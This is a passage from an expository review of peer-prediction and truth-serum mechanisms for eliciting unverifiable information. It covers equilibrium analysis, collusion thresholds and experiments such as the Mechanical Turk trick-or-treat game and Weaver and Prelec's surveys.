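Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee that honest people earn anything, either. Kong shows that with equal sets of answers, every such measure contains the squared determinant as a factor. In the example with bland, spoiled and fine meals, there are three answers but only two kinds of kitchen, so the determinant is zero and honest diners would earn nothing on average, however many restaurants they rated.

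Kong also gives a four-task rule for any number of answers, with a weaker guarantee. No strategy of ignoring the signals, swapping the answers around, or mixing the two beats honesty, but merging answers can. For example, at the kitchens, a diner facing an honest peer averages 0.00097 if she is honest and 0.00122 if she calls her spoiled meals bland.

The centre can also let the number of tasks vary. If two diners' first three pairs of reports under the four-task table are identical, the payment will be zero whatever the fourth pair is, so the centre needn't ask for it. Aznag and colleagues describe a different measure that requires only three tasks on average and rewards any correlation, including that of the kitchens. But a diner can manipulate the fastest version. Once her first two reports match each other and her peer's first two do too, the payment grows until she repeats that answer,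 so she can earn more by avoiding it and answering more questions.

### Similar tasks and consistent strategies

All these rules assume that, before doing any task, respondents expect the same answer probabilities and the same correlations on each one. If some restaurants in the batch have famous names and others don't, diners can base their answers on the names, which they can all easily see, instead of on the food, and this can earn them more than answering honestly.

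Most of the proofs also assume that each respondent uses the same strategy on every task, so that her report on one restaurant depends only on her meal there. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, points out that this assumption is doubtful for a student who receives all her grading assignments together. She may adjust her marks to avoid failing everyone, and a conference reviewer may avoid rejecting every assigned paper.

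Frongillo studies the original version of the determinant rule, which splits the tasks into two groups, calculates a determinant from the counts in each group and multiplies the two determinants. He proves that honesty is still a best response, even compared with strategies that depend on all the signals at once, provided each of the others uses a single strategy for all tasks.

Without that condition, the guarantee fails. Suppose two respondents always see the same signal, which is high or low with equal probability, and they have four tasks. If they report honestly, they earn 1/4 on average. If both report high, low, high, low without looking, each determinant is 1 and they earn 1, so this uninformative strategy pays four times as much as honesty. The respondents need to agree only on the order of the tasks. Kong, Ma and Wu assume that each respondent receives the tasks in a separate random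 order, which would prevent this pattern unless respondents can recognise the tasks by their content.

### Ranking instead of rating

The rules so far adjust the reward for agreement because some answers are more common than others. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid this adjustment by asking each respondent to rank several items. The centre checks whether she and her peer put each pair of items in the same order. The payment rises with the number of pairs on which they agree, a count based on Kendall's tau. The scoring rule is fixed, so the centre doesn't have to estimate any frequencies.

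To see why flat agreement can now work, suppose a diner ate at two of the restaurants, and liked her meal at A but disliked her meal at B. She still thinks a peer probably liked B (probability 0.54). But the chance that he liked A and disliked B is 0.82 × 0.46 = 0.38, while the chance of the opposite is 0.18 × 0.54 = 0.10. If he has a preference between the two, that preference is almost four times as likely to agree with hers as to disagree. The good reputation that made her want to hide her disappointment applies equally to both restaurants, so it cancels out in the comparison.

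This requires that respondents have no reason to favour any item in advance, and that each respondent's impressions are more likely to put two items in their true order than in the reverse order. Respondents may differ in accuracy. Several standard statistical models of ranking meet these conditions. The first condition fails if everyone knows beforehand that A is the better restaurant, because a diner who had an unusually bad meal there would again expect most people to disagree with her.

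Under these conditions, if the others are honest, an honest respondent is at least as likely as one who lies to earn any given amount or more. Honesty therefore maximises the average payment and is also the best choice for someone who would accept a lower average to avoid risk. The rules that depend on averages don't guarantee that honesty is best for such a person, and the determinant rule's rare large gains and losses would put them off.

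Chen and colleagues tested the score on simulated rankings and on a dataset of people's sushi preferences, where it distinguished careful from careless reports better than the alternatives they compared it with. However, if all respondents rank the restaurants alphabetically, they still agree on every pair and earn the maximum. Chen and colleagues exclude this case from their proof that honesty earns the most by assuming that respondents can't coordinate on any such outside ordering.

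## Can honesty be made the best-paid equilibrium?

With many similar tasks, the centre can subtract the matches that happen by chance, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. It can't do this with a single question because it has no other tasks to compare. Under most of the single-question rules described so far, some unanimous answer pays more than honesty.

### The limit with one peer

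Suppose a diner can report "liked" or "disliked", and her payment depends only on her own report and one peer's. Any such rule is a table of four payments. Let x be how much more she earns by saying "liked" than "disliked" when her peer says "liked". Let y be how much more she earns by saying "disliked" than "liked" when her peer says "disliked".

If the others are honest, a satisfied diner strictly prefers honesty when 0.82x > 0.18y, and a disappointed diner does when 0.46y > 0.54x. So y must be above 1.17x and below 4.56x, which is possible only if x and y are both positive.

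A match therefore pays more than a mismatch whatever the peer says, so the largest payment in the table is for a match. If everyone gives the answer that earns this payment, they are in an equilibrium that pays more than honesty, as under Miller and colleagues' method. The same argument applies to any two positively correlated signals. No scoring rule or weighting can avoid the problem as long as each payment depends on a single peer.

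### Making payments depend on everyone else

Jurca and Faltings avoided this limit by basing each payment on all the other reports. The centre can then reward a diner for disagreeing when everyone else gives the same answer, so unanimity is no longer an equilibrium.

At the restaurant, this takes at least four respondents. With three, "liked" would have to pay more than "disliked" when neither of the other two said "liked", and less when both did. But a good meal makes it more likely that both others said "liked", which is when "disliked" pays more. So any rule that makes disappointed diners say "disliked" will make satisfied diners say it too, whatever the centre pays when the other two disagree.

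With four diners, the centre could use these payments:

| Other diners who say "liked" | Payment for "liked" | Payment for "disliked" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0 | $1 |
| 2 | $7 | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | $10 |
| 0 | $1 | $0 |

If the others are honest, a satisfied diner expects $1.79 for honesty and $1.54 for lying, while a disappointed diner expects $3.44 for honesty and $2.08 for lying. If the other three give the same answer whether or not they liked the meal, a diner gains a dollar by giving the opposite answer. If the others swap the two answers, a disappointed diner expects $2.48 for swapping too and $2.91 for saying "disliked", so she doesn't swap. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium in which all diners follow the same rule and nobody randomises.

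Jurca and Faltings compute such payments by optimisation for each prior. Kong and colleagues object that this method lacks the simplicity of a closed formula and leaves open what happens when respondents randomise. The table above shows that randomising can pay more than honesty. If all four diners skip the meal and say "liked" at random about 60% of the time, neither answer pays better than the other, so this is an equilibrium. It pays each diner about $3.09, while honest diners average $2.20.

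Equilibria in which diners play different roles also remain. Suppose three diners always say "disliked" and the fourth always says "liked". The three earn $10 each, the fourth earns $1, and nobody gains by switching alone. The fourth diner would prefer that everyone answer honestly, but a group that ate together often could take turns in that role.

Respondents can make all these plans before the meal. Jurca and Faltings also found that several equilibria always remain when respondents coordinate after seeing their signals, but left open whether honesty could be the best-paid one.

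### Choosing the scoring rule

Kong and colleagues allow the other equilibria but try to make them pay less than honesty. They return to the original method, in which the centre knows the prior and scores the forecast that each answer implies.

Their main tool is a *best-response plot*, which shows each strategy the other diners might use as a point. The first coordinate is the probability a disappointed diner assigns to a peer saying "liked", and the second is the probability a satisfied diner assigns to it. Honesty is the point (0.54, 0.82). Everyone saying "liked" is (1, 1), everyone saying "disliked" is (0, 0), and everyone swapping is (0.46, 0.18). All other strategies lie in the parallelogram with these four corners.

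A diner's best response is to say "liked" if her probability is above the scoring rule's threshold, which was about 0.69 for the logarithmic rule. The threshold divides the plot into four quadrants, each with its own best response. To find the equilibria, Kong and colleagues look for points where the diners' strategy is a best response to itself. These include points on the boundaries, where diners are indifferent and may randomise. They prove that in every equilibrium all respondents use the same strategy, and that the set of equilibria depends only on the threshold.

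The plot also makes payments easier to compare. Within each quadrant, the payment for the best response changes linearly with the two probabilities, so strategies that pay the same lie on a straight line. The centre chooses the scoring rule to tilt these lines until honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals.

The logarithmic rule doesn't make honesty the best-paid equilibrium in the restaurant example. In another equilibrium, satisfied diners are honest and disappointed diners say "liked" a third of the time. That equilibrium pays −0.45 on average, compared with −0.53 for honesty.

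For payments between $0 and $1, Kong and colleagues work out the rule that gives honesty the largest lead. At the restaurant, a match on "disliked" pays $1, a mismatch pays nothing, and a match on "liked" pays

√(0.46 × 0.18 / (0.54 × 0.82)) = $0.43.

Honest diners now average 38.1 cents. The next-best-paid equilibria, one in which some disappointed diners say "liked" and one in which some satisfied diners say "disliked", both pay 36.1 cents. They pay the same because tilting the lines further would lower one payment and raise the other, reducing honesty's lead. Under frequency-weighted payment, scaled so that a match on "disliked" also pays $1, honesty leads by only 0.6 cents.

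The best formula differs for some other priors, and for some the centre can get arbitrarily close to the largest possible lead but not reach it. If the two answers are equally common, honesty can't have a lead, because swapping them pays the same.

### Fining people when all the others agree

If every diner says "disliked", each still earns a full dollar under this rule. Kong and colleagues therefore add a fine, which a diner pays if all the *other* diners gave the same answer. Her own report doesn't affect whether she pays it, so her incentives don't change and neither do the equilibria. The fine changes only how much diners earn in each equilibrium.

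The fine has to be large enough to make unanimity unattractive. But honest diners also sometimes all agree, and a large fine could then make honesty pay less than one of its rivals. With 31 diners, the chance that 30 honest diners all agree is about 3.0%, almost entirely because good restaurants please so many people. Honesty beats everyone saying "disliked" if the fine F satisfies

0.381 − 0.030F > 1 − F,

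so F must be above 63.8 cents. To be sure that honesty also beats its other rivals, even if they never trigger the fine, 0.030F must be less than honesty's lead of 1.95 cents. F must therefore be below 65.6 cents. With 30 diners, no fine is sure to meet both conditions. With 61, the chance of honest unanimity is only 0.13%, and any fine between 62 cents and about $15 works.

Kong and colleagues give a similar figure of at most 30 respondents needed for a product whose share of satisfied customers is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

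Diners could avoid the fine by having 29 people say "disliked" and two say "liked". The 29 would earn 93 cents each and the other two about a cent. But either of the two could earn 97 cents by switching to "disliked", so the others would have to compensate them and trust them to keep their word.

The centre can set the payments only if it knows how likely a peer is to have liked the meal after either kind of meal. It also needs an upper limit on the chance that all but one of the respondents have the same signal, which it uses to set the fine. The method covers only two answers, with positively correlated signals and a prior that all respondents share.

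### Why swapping the answers can pay as much as honesty

A *detail-free* mechanism works without the centre knowing the prior. Kong and Schoenebeck prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that no such mechanism can always pay strictly more for honesty than for a relabelling equilibrium.

To see why, imagine two cities. In the first, restaurants have the probabilities used so far. In the second, the probabilities for "liked" and "disliked" are swapped, so 75% of diners dislike their meals, and a diner who disliked hers thinks the probability that a peer did too is 0.82. If everyone in the first city swaps the two answers, their reports and any forecasts they submit follow exactly the same pattern as honest ones in the second city.

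A centre that doesn't know which city it is in must use one payment formula for both. Swapping in the first city therefore pays the same as honesty in the second, and swapping in the second pays the same as honesty in the first. Honesty can't pay strictly more than swapping in both cities, because it would have to pay more in the first city than in the second and also more in the second than in the first. With more than two answers, the same argument uses a longer chain of cities that leads back to the first. The focal version of peer prediction avoids the problem because its centre knows the prior, and so knows which city it is in.

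Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it takes as much effort as honesty and also requires extreme coordination. This is plausible for words like "liked" and "disliked", whose ordinary meaning suggests the honest answer to respondents. The argument is weaker if the answers are arbitrary codes such as "type 1" and "type 2", though the centre can still recover the honest answers if it learns which labels were swapped.

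### The Disagreement Mechanism

Kong and Schoenebeck designed the Disagreement Mechanism so that honesty would pay more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Each respondent gives an answer and a forecast of the others' answers, as in the Bayesian truth serum. The mechanism needs only a few respondents, works with any finite number of possible answers, and makes honesty a strict equilibrium.

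The mechanism rewards individuals for agreement and the whole group for disagreement. Respondents who plan a common answer can predict one another better, so each does best to agree with the others. But planning a common answer reduces disagreement across the group, which lowers everyone's payment. Adding the group reward doesn't change which strategies are equilibria.

Disagreement here means that people with different answers make different forecasts. Kong and Schoenebeck measure how far apart two forecasts p and q are with the Hellinger divergence, Σ(√p(x) − √q(x))², summed over the possible answers x. Honest diners forecast either 82% or 54% for "liked", which gives a divergence of 0.094. If disappointed diners instead say "liked" half the time and everyone knows it, the forecasts become 91% and 77%, and the divergence falls to 0.038. If everyone says "liked", every forecast is 100% and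 the divergence is zero. If everyone swaps the two answers, the forecasts for "liked" become 18% and 46%, but the divergence stays at 0.094.

The other equilibria pay strictly less than honesty only if each answer leads the centre to a different forecast. In the earlier example of cold and salty soup, both complaints imply the same forecast, so reporting all cold soup as salty can pay as much as honesty.

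The guarantee is weaker when respondents use different strategies. Some of the resulting equilibria may pay more than honesty in a small group, but the possible gain approaches zero as the group grows. In a large enough group, any equilibrium that isn't close to honesty or relabelling pays strictly less than honesty.

### A market that resolves itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) rewards respondents for improving a shared forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the restaurant is good. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the truth.

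Suppose a respondent changes the forecast from q₀ to q₁, and the last forecast is r. She receives

Σ r(x) ln(q₁(x) / q₀(x)),

summed over the two possible outcomes x. If she repeats the previous forecast, the logarithm is zero, so she earns nothing. An honest first diner who moves the forecast from its starting value of 0.70 expects 0.05 if she liked her meal and 0.37 if she didn't.

The danger is that a forecaster might influence the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which one person's signal can move the probability from 0.50 to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the next person knows almost nothing more. If the first person's honest forecast is 0.49 and the next person's forecast settles the market, the first person earns much more by claiming 0.99, because the next person believes her and gives a matching forecast.

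They prevent this by requiring enough later respondents with independent information to outweigh any attempt to mislead them. For the restaurant, their formula requires 23 such respondents. The last 23 respondents have too few people after them, so they receive a flat fee instead. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, because the market closes at a random time.

If everyone reports the same probability regardless of their meal, everyone after the first person leaves the forecast unchanged and earns nothing apart from any flat fee. The first person can earn something by moving the market from its starting forecast to the agreed one. If all diners declare the restaurant almost certainly bad, she earns up to ln(1/0.3) = 1.20, while the respondents in a long honest market together earn about 0.61 on average. A group that shared the first person's earnings could therefore still profit, but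 the total is limited however many people join.

Relabelling equilibria also remain. Respondents must share a prior, and their signals must be independent given the true outcome. The market suits questions about a hidden fact better than questions about taste, because it collects probabilities instead of each person's own opinion.

### When only some people collude

Comparing equilibria shows what respondents could gain if they all changed strategy together, but in practice a group of friends might collude while everyone else stays honest. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) analyze Miller and colleagues' method when each payment is an average over all the other respondents. They prove that there is an exact threshold for how large such a group must be to profit, and that it depends on the prior, the scoring rule and the number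 of respondents.

They assume that the group makes its plan before anyone sees a signal. A website could enforce this by showing the task and requiring an answer within 30 seconds. Bold members join if they expect to gain on average. Cautious members join only if the plan leaves them no worse off whichever signal they receive. The smallest group that cautious members would join is therefore at least as large as the smallest group that bold members would join.

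In an example by Han and colleagues, each of 100 respondents receives a high signal with probability 2/3 and a low one otherwise. Another person's signal matches the respondent's with probability 0.8 if the respondent's is high and 0.6 if it is low. Under their quadratic scores, members of a group that always reports "high" earn more on average than by reporting honestly once the group has 28 members. Those with low signals still lose by doing this until the group has 45 members.

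The same comparison for a large crowd of diners gives these shares:

| Payment rule | The group always says | Group gains on average | No member loses, whatever her meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic scores | "liked" | 14% | 30% |
| Frequency-weighted payment | "disliked" | 9% | 11% |
| $0.43 for a match on "liked", $1 on "disliked" | "disliked" | 17% | 21% |

The fine for unanimity hardly affects the last row. It applies to a diner only if all the others agree, so a group that makes up a fifth of the crowd almost never pays it.

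Members of a group that profits from colluding may still gain by breaking the agreement. Under the logarithmic scores, a group with 20% of the crowd gains on average by always saying "liked", but a disappointed member would earn more by reporting honestly. She no longer has a reason to do so once about a third of the others always say "liked". A smaller group needs some way to enforce the agreement.

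### Does it matter which equilibrium pays best?

Neither the fine nor the reward for group disagreement changes what a single respondent should do. If a diner expects everyone else to say "disliked", she still does best to say it too, even if they would all earn more by all being honest. Which equilibrium pays best therefore matters only if respondents can choose one together or expect the others to look for the best-paid one.

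Strangers who answer once may not be able to do either. For them, it is more useful to ask how many dishonest people it takes before honesty stops being the best reply. With payments of $0.43 and $1, with or without the fine, a satisfied diner stays honest until about 15% of the others always say "disliked". Under frequency-weighted payment, the threshold is 9%.

People who can choose an equilibrium together may also be able to collude in smaller groups, compensate the two diners who say "liked" to avoid the fine, or take turns in the worst-paid role. Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium therefore protects the centre mainly against people who can agree on a plan but can't enforce it.

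The comparison also leaves out effort. Suppose judging a meal takes a dollar's worth of effort, and the centre multiplies the payments to cover it. With 31 diners and a fine midway between the two limits, honest diners would average about $6.39, or $5.39 after subtracting their effort. If everyone said "disliked" without eating, they would keep about $6.24, so the centre would need more diners and a larger fine to make honesty pay more.

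Honesty's two-cent lead over an equilibrium that takes algebra to find probably matters little to most respondents. The equilibrium in which everyone says "disliked" and gets the highest possible payment is much easier to find, so removing that reward seems more valuable than making honesty pay more than every equilibrium in which people randomise. A centre could settle for making all equilibria pay the same, and Kong and colleagues mention a mechanism by Lambert and Shoham that does this. But under that mechanism, a respondent generally has no strict incentive to be honest, even if everyone else is.

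If honesty pays best, the centre can tell respondents so, and Kong and colleagues note that a real surveyor would have good reason to tell them about the truthful equilibrium. That advice is easier to follow when respondents can't all earn more by agreeing to ignore it.

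## The trick-or-treat experiment

Researchers can use theory to find the equilibria of a payment rule, but not to predict which one people will reach. In 2014, Gao and colleagues published the first controlled experiment on this question. They recruited players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had small groups play the same game many times.

### The game

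In the story that players read, some children go trick-or-treating at a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. House A gives out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and house B gives out 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks each child which candy she got, and pays her based on her claim and the other children's claims. The candy is the signal, the claim is the report and the clown is the centre.

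Overall, 45% of the candies are M&M's and 55% are gummy bears. A player with M&M's should assign probability 0.59 to another player having them too, and a player with gummy bears should assign probability 0.66 to another player having gummy bears. Unlike the disappointed diner, neither expects to be in the minority, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium even under flat agreement.

Players went through an 11-page picture tutorial and had three attempts to score at least 80% on a quiz. Of those who tried the quiz, 79% eventually passed. The story made clear that players could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of the others' claims in earlier rounds. Each player was paid $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. A typical game lasted five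 minutes.

1,988 people played 861 games. Gao and colleagues excluded 37 games in which a player lost their connection. This left just over 100 groups for each of four peer-prediction payment tables, and 411 people who played alone for constant pay.

### Telling honesty from a fixed answer

A player who receives M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest, or she may claim M&M's every time. To tell these strategies apart, Gao and colleagues used a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model that infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. Here the state is the player's strategy, given by two probabilities: how often she claims M&M's after receiving M&M's, and how often she claims them after receiving gummy bears. Honesty is (1, 0), and always claiming M&M's is (1, 1).

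The model estimates which strategies exist, how many players start with each, and how often players switch. Gao and colleagues chose four strategies per payment table, using a criterion that penalises extra ones. They didn't specify the strategies in advance, but most of the estimated strategies were close to honesty or a fixed answer. In the first treatment, for example, the estimates were (0.99, 0.04), (1.00, 0.99), (0.13, 0.09) and a mixed strategy, (0.82, 0.45). Players kept the same strategy for about ten rounds on average.

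The model assumes that a player's next strategy depends only on her current one, and not on what the others claimed. This is unrealistic for people trying to coordinate. As a check, Gao and colleagues also counted the games in which all the claims fitted one equilibrium for at least the last five rounds, and got almost the same results.

### Paying for a match with one peer

In the first two treatments, groups of three played 20 rounds, and each player's payment depended on the claim of one randomly chosen peer. The first treatment used this table:

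| Player's claim | Peer claims M&M's | Peer claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Players average $0.91 per round if everyone is honest, but earn $1.20 if they all claim gummy bears and $1.50 if they all claim M&M's.

A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to this strategy during the game. The share of games in which all three players used it rose from 8% to about 46%. About 15% of players were honest throughout, but only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest (Gao and colleagues give a figure below 4% elsewhere).

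Players seem to have responded to what others in their group did. If the two thirds who ended up always claiming M&M's had been spread across groups at random, about 30% of groups would have consisted entirely of such players, but 46% did. The payments explain why, since one player who always claims M&M's is enough to let the other two expect to earn more by lying when they hold gummy bears. If one player always claims M&M's and another is honest, the third, holding gummy bears, expects $1.04 for claiming M&M's and $0.60 for telling the truth.

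Because $1.50 was so easy to spot, Gao and colleagues made the second table symmetric. It used flat agreement with a small consolation payment, so any match paid $1.50 and any mismatch paid $0.10. They hoped players who couldn't talk would find it hard to choose between two equally good fixed answers.

This helped at first, with 32% of players starting out honest, compared with 16% under the first table. But by the end, 36% of games had settled on everyone claiming gummy bears, and fewer than 4% on everyone being honest. Nearly all the players who started honest and then switched chose gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said they had deliberately coordinated on gummy bears after realising that others were more likely to receive them.

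The difference in the prior was only 55% to 45%, but it was enough for respondents to work out which false answer to agree on. This is awkward for the theory, which assumes that respondents know the prior so that they can work out that honesty is their best reply.

### Making unanimity unattractive

For the next two treatments, Gao and colleagues used groups of four and based each payment on all three of the other claims, following Jurca and Faltings's way around the limit with one peer. One table removed the unanimous equilibria, and the other kept them but paid very little for them:

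| Others who claim M&M's | Unanimity removed: claim M&M's | Unanimity removed: claim gummy bears | Unanimity underpaid: claim M&M's | Unanimity underpaid: claim gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |

With unanimity removed, uninformative equilibria still exist in which three players always claim one candy and earn $1.50 each, while the fourth always claims the other and earns $0.90. Three players earn far more this way than by being honest, and the fourth earns about the same. But these equilibria are hard to find without talking, and fewer than 5% of games reached one.

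No game reached the truthful equilibrium, although 20% of players were honest throughout. More than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, claiming M&M's 54% of the time when they had them and 42% when they didn't. Gao and colleagues suggest that the payment table may have been too complex for these players to decide on a strategy. Tossing a coin is also an equilibrium here. It pays $0.81, which is less than honesty pays, and 11% of games appeared to be in it.

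Under the rule that paid less for unanimity, players who all made the same claim would earn $0.15 each, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Over 30 rounds, fewer than 2% of games settled on M&M's and none settled on gummy bears. Again, no game reached the truthful equilibrium. This time 16% of players were honest throughout, and by the end 26% always claimed M&M's.

So removing the bad equilibria, or making them pay poorly, didn't produce the good one. This is the most important result for anyone designing payment rules, but two things make it weaker than it seems.

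First, a game counts as truthful only if all four players are honest. If 20% of players are honest and spread at random, about one group in 600 will be all honest, so finding none among 103 groups isn't surprising. Even if two thirds of players had been honest, only about a fifth of groups would have counted as truthful. The share of honest players is a fairer measure, and it was low under both tables.

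Second, the incentive to be honest wasn't equally strong in each treatment. The prior and the payment tables give the following amounts per round, assuming that the other players are honest:

| Payment table | Gain from honesty with M&M's | Gain from honesty with gummy bears | Average if all are honest | Average that players earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's pays best | $0.25 | $0.33 | $0.91 | $1.13 |
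| Flat agreement | $0.25 | $0.46 | $0.98 | $1.05 |
| Unanimity removed | $0.17 | $0.17 | $0.91 | $0.87 |
| Unanimity underpaid | $0.31 | $0.02 | $0.50 | $0.57 |

In the last row, a player with gummy bears gains two cents by admitting it, but only if everyone else is honest. If one of the other three always claims M&M's, she earns 8.5 cents more by claiming M&M's too. Against honest opponents, a player who claimed M&M's in all 30 rounds would have earned a bonus only about one cent smaller than an honest player's. The treatment therefore provides little evidence about what people do when unanimity pays badly and honesty pays clearly better than lying.

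Players in that treatment also earned more than they would have if everyone had been honest. The table pays $1.50 for claiming M&M's when exactly two others do, so a group in which three players claim M&M's and one claims gummy bears averages $1.15 per player. This isn't an equilibrium of a single round, because the player claiming gummy bears would gain five cents by switching to M&M's. But the same four people played 30 rounds together, so they could in principle have taken turns claiming gummy bears.

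### Compared with constant pay

The last treatment paid $0.90 in every round, whatever the player claimed. Two thirds of these players were honest in every round, though honesty earned them nothing extra. A few behaved oddly, and one of the four estimated strategies was close to claiming the opposite candy each time, which also gained the player nothing.

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. They suspect that players paid a fixed amount were honest because honesty was easiest, and that a payment table prompts people to look for a better strategy.

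However, the groups differed in more than how they were paid. The players on constant pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims, whereas the others played in groups and saw what their peers did. A group that saw one another's claims but received constant pay would have separated the two effects. Gao and colleagues also ran the treatments one after another and used the early results to design the later ones, so differences between the people they recruited at different times may also have affected the results.

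Before anyone had seen any claims, only 16% of players began with the honest strategy when M&M's paid best, and 32% did under flat agreement. These figures are rough because the model estimates a player's first strategy partly from what she did later. But both are so far below two thirds that watching the others probably isn't the whole explanation.

The game also unusually favoured constant pay, because players only had to repeat what they saw on the screen. Lehmann makes this objection and adds that playing many rounds with the same people made it very easy to learn to game the payments. Kong and colleagues point out that players learned only what each combination of claims would pay, not that honesty was an equilibrium.

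Gao and colleagues accept the points about effort and repetition. They propose mixing the players into new groups each round, and they think peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than acting strategically. Constant pay would probably do worse at such tasks. But giving a fixed answer also saves that effort, so players who can see how to agree on one have even more reason to do it. Their experiment can't show which effect is larger.

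Crowd workers on real tasks may also coordinate better than the players did. Mechanical Turk workers constantly discuss tasks on outside forums, and Gao and colleagues had to monitor these forums to keep people from discussing the game. An employer who used the same payments for months would have trouble preventing such discussion.

### Later experiments

The May 2025 version of Lehmann's review mentions no direct replication. It describes one other test of peer prediction, a 2020 forecasting study by Mandal and colleagues. Lehmann finds that study unconvincing, partly because it scored participants against averaged forecasts from an earlier tournament that had paid its members for accuracy. The participants weren't scored against one another, so they had no chance to agree on a false answer.

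In another experiment, reported in *Truth by Consensus* (Camera, Garratt and Monnet, 2024), people decided by majority what had happened in an event they had all observed. They routinely misreported it when doing so could earn them money. By contrast, a field experiment in *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) found that honest answers maximised respondents' subjective expected payoff under the robust Bayesian truth serum.

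Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, came closest to running the test that Gao and colleagues called for, with a signal that takes effort to get. They showed 210 American students ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A coin toss had made one box in each pair the "actual" one, and participants had to pick a box. Before picking, they could see one ball drawn from the actual box, but only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits.

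The payment rule was simpler than the one in the candy tables. Each box came with the percentage of people expected to pick it. Participants who picked a box earned one penny for each percentage point the actual share was above that figure, and lost one penny for each point it was below. For example, if the expected share was 60% and 82% picked the box, each of them earned 22p. With two answers, this gives the same incentives as frequency-weighted payment.

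Participants did the counting 14 to 16 percentage points more often under this payment than for a flat fee. Paying them for picking the correct box, which a centre can do only if it knows the truth, raised the rate by 23 points. Participants who had seen a ball mostly picked the box it pointed to, and those on the flat fee did so just as often. Peer payments therefore got people to do more work, but there was little dishonesty for them to reduce.

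Participants could have earned much more by coordinating. In a pair with expected shares of 60% and 40%, they would have made almost 60p each if nearly everyone had picked the less popular box, compared with about 20p for picking the correct box when everyone was honest. But there was no sign that they tried. People who skipped the counting picked each box about as often as expected. Each pair appeared only once, so participants, unlike the candy players, had no identical rounds in which to converge on an answer.

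Baillon and colleagues also ran a survey with the kind of control group that the candy experiment lacked. They asked British students whether they had been in situations that broke Covid guidance in the past week, such as sharing a lift. Some received a flat fee, some received a flat fee and saw how many people had said yes the week before, and some saw the same figures and bet on them. When students were asked whether a situation had occurred at least once, betting raised the share who said yes by 8 to 11 percentage points compared with the flat fee alone. Seeing the earlier answers without betting on them had no significant effect.

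## Truth serums in surveys and field studies

The players in the candy game could see the payment for every combination of claims, but nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium. Researchers who use a truth serum in a survey usually tell respondents that honest answers earn the most, but don't explain how they calculate the payments. If these respondents answer differently from people paid a flat fee, the payments may be the cause, or respondents may simply have believed what they were told.

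### Claiming to know things that don't exist

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items they recognised on a list of names, brands and technical terms. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of these was probably exaggerating or being careless.

Their first experiment had 133 participants in university laboratories. The researchers told the truth-serum groups that the scoring rewarded honesty, and that an MIT professor had invented it and published it in *Science*. The top-scoring third would each receive $25. In the control groups, the researchers simply asked for honest answers, and a random third received $25. Some participants in each condition also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

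In the second experiment, 117 students answered online. Those in the truth-serum groups earned, in dollars, 1.5 times their information score for each item, and those in the control groups earned a flat 25 cents. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item was now 25 cents.

| Items claimed as recognised | Control | Control with bonus | Truth serum | Truth serum with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
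| First experiment: invented | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| First experiment: real | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Second experiment: invented | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Second experiment: real | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |

The bonus alone more than doubled the false claims, but it had almost no effect on people who had heard that honest answers earn more. Claims about real items fell much less than claims about invented ones, so the truth-serum groups weren't just saying "no" more often. In the first experiment, the truth-serum groups spent almost a minute longer on the survey.

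Some false claims were probably honest mistakes. Even with the truth serum, 54% of respondents in the second experiment said they recognised "interjunction", presumably because it looks like "interjection". One of the supposedly invented items, "capacitance", is a real term in physics. A truth serum can't correct honest mistakes, because it rewards people for reporting what they believe.

In another experiment with 70 participants, Weaver and Prelec compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups earned a bonus for each item they claimed. The oath group claimed 52% of the invented items, and the truth-serum group claimed 21%. The experiment had no untreated group, so it doesn't show whether the oath had any effect.

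### Admitting to questionable research

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used a similar announcement to ask about behaviour people might want to hide. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded to an anonymous survey about ten questionable research practices. A third of those who started didn't finish.

Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't pay respondents according to their scores, so they gave money to charity instead. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, and gave them a link to Prelec's article about the scoring method. They told the control group only that there would be a donation.

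The truth-serum group admitted more often to stopping data collection early because they already had the result they wanted (22.5% compared with 15.6%) and to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted (35.0% compared with 27.0%). Only these two of the ten differences met the study's threshold for statistical significance. The truth-serum group also admitted more often to falsifying data (1.7% compared with 0.6%), but that difference could be chance. About 27% of each group admitted to leaving some of a study's conditions out of a paper.

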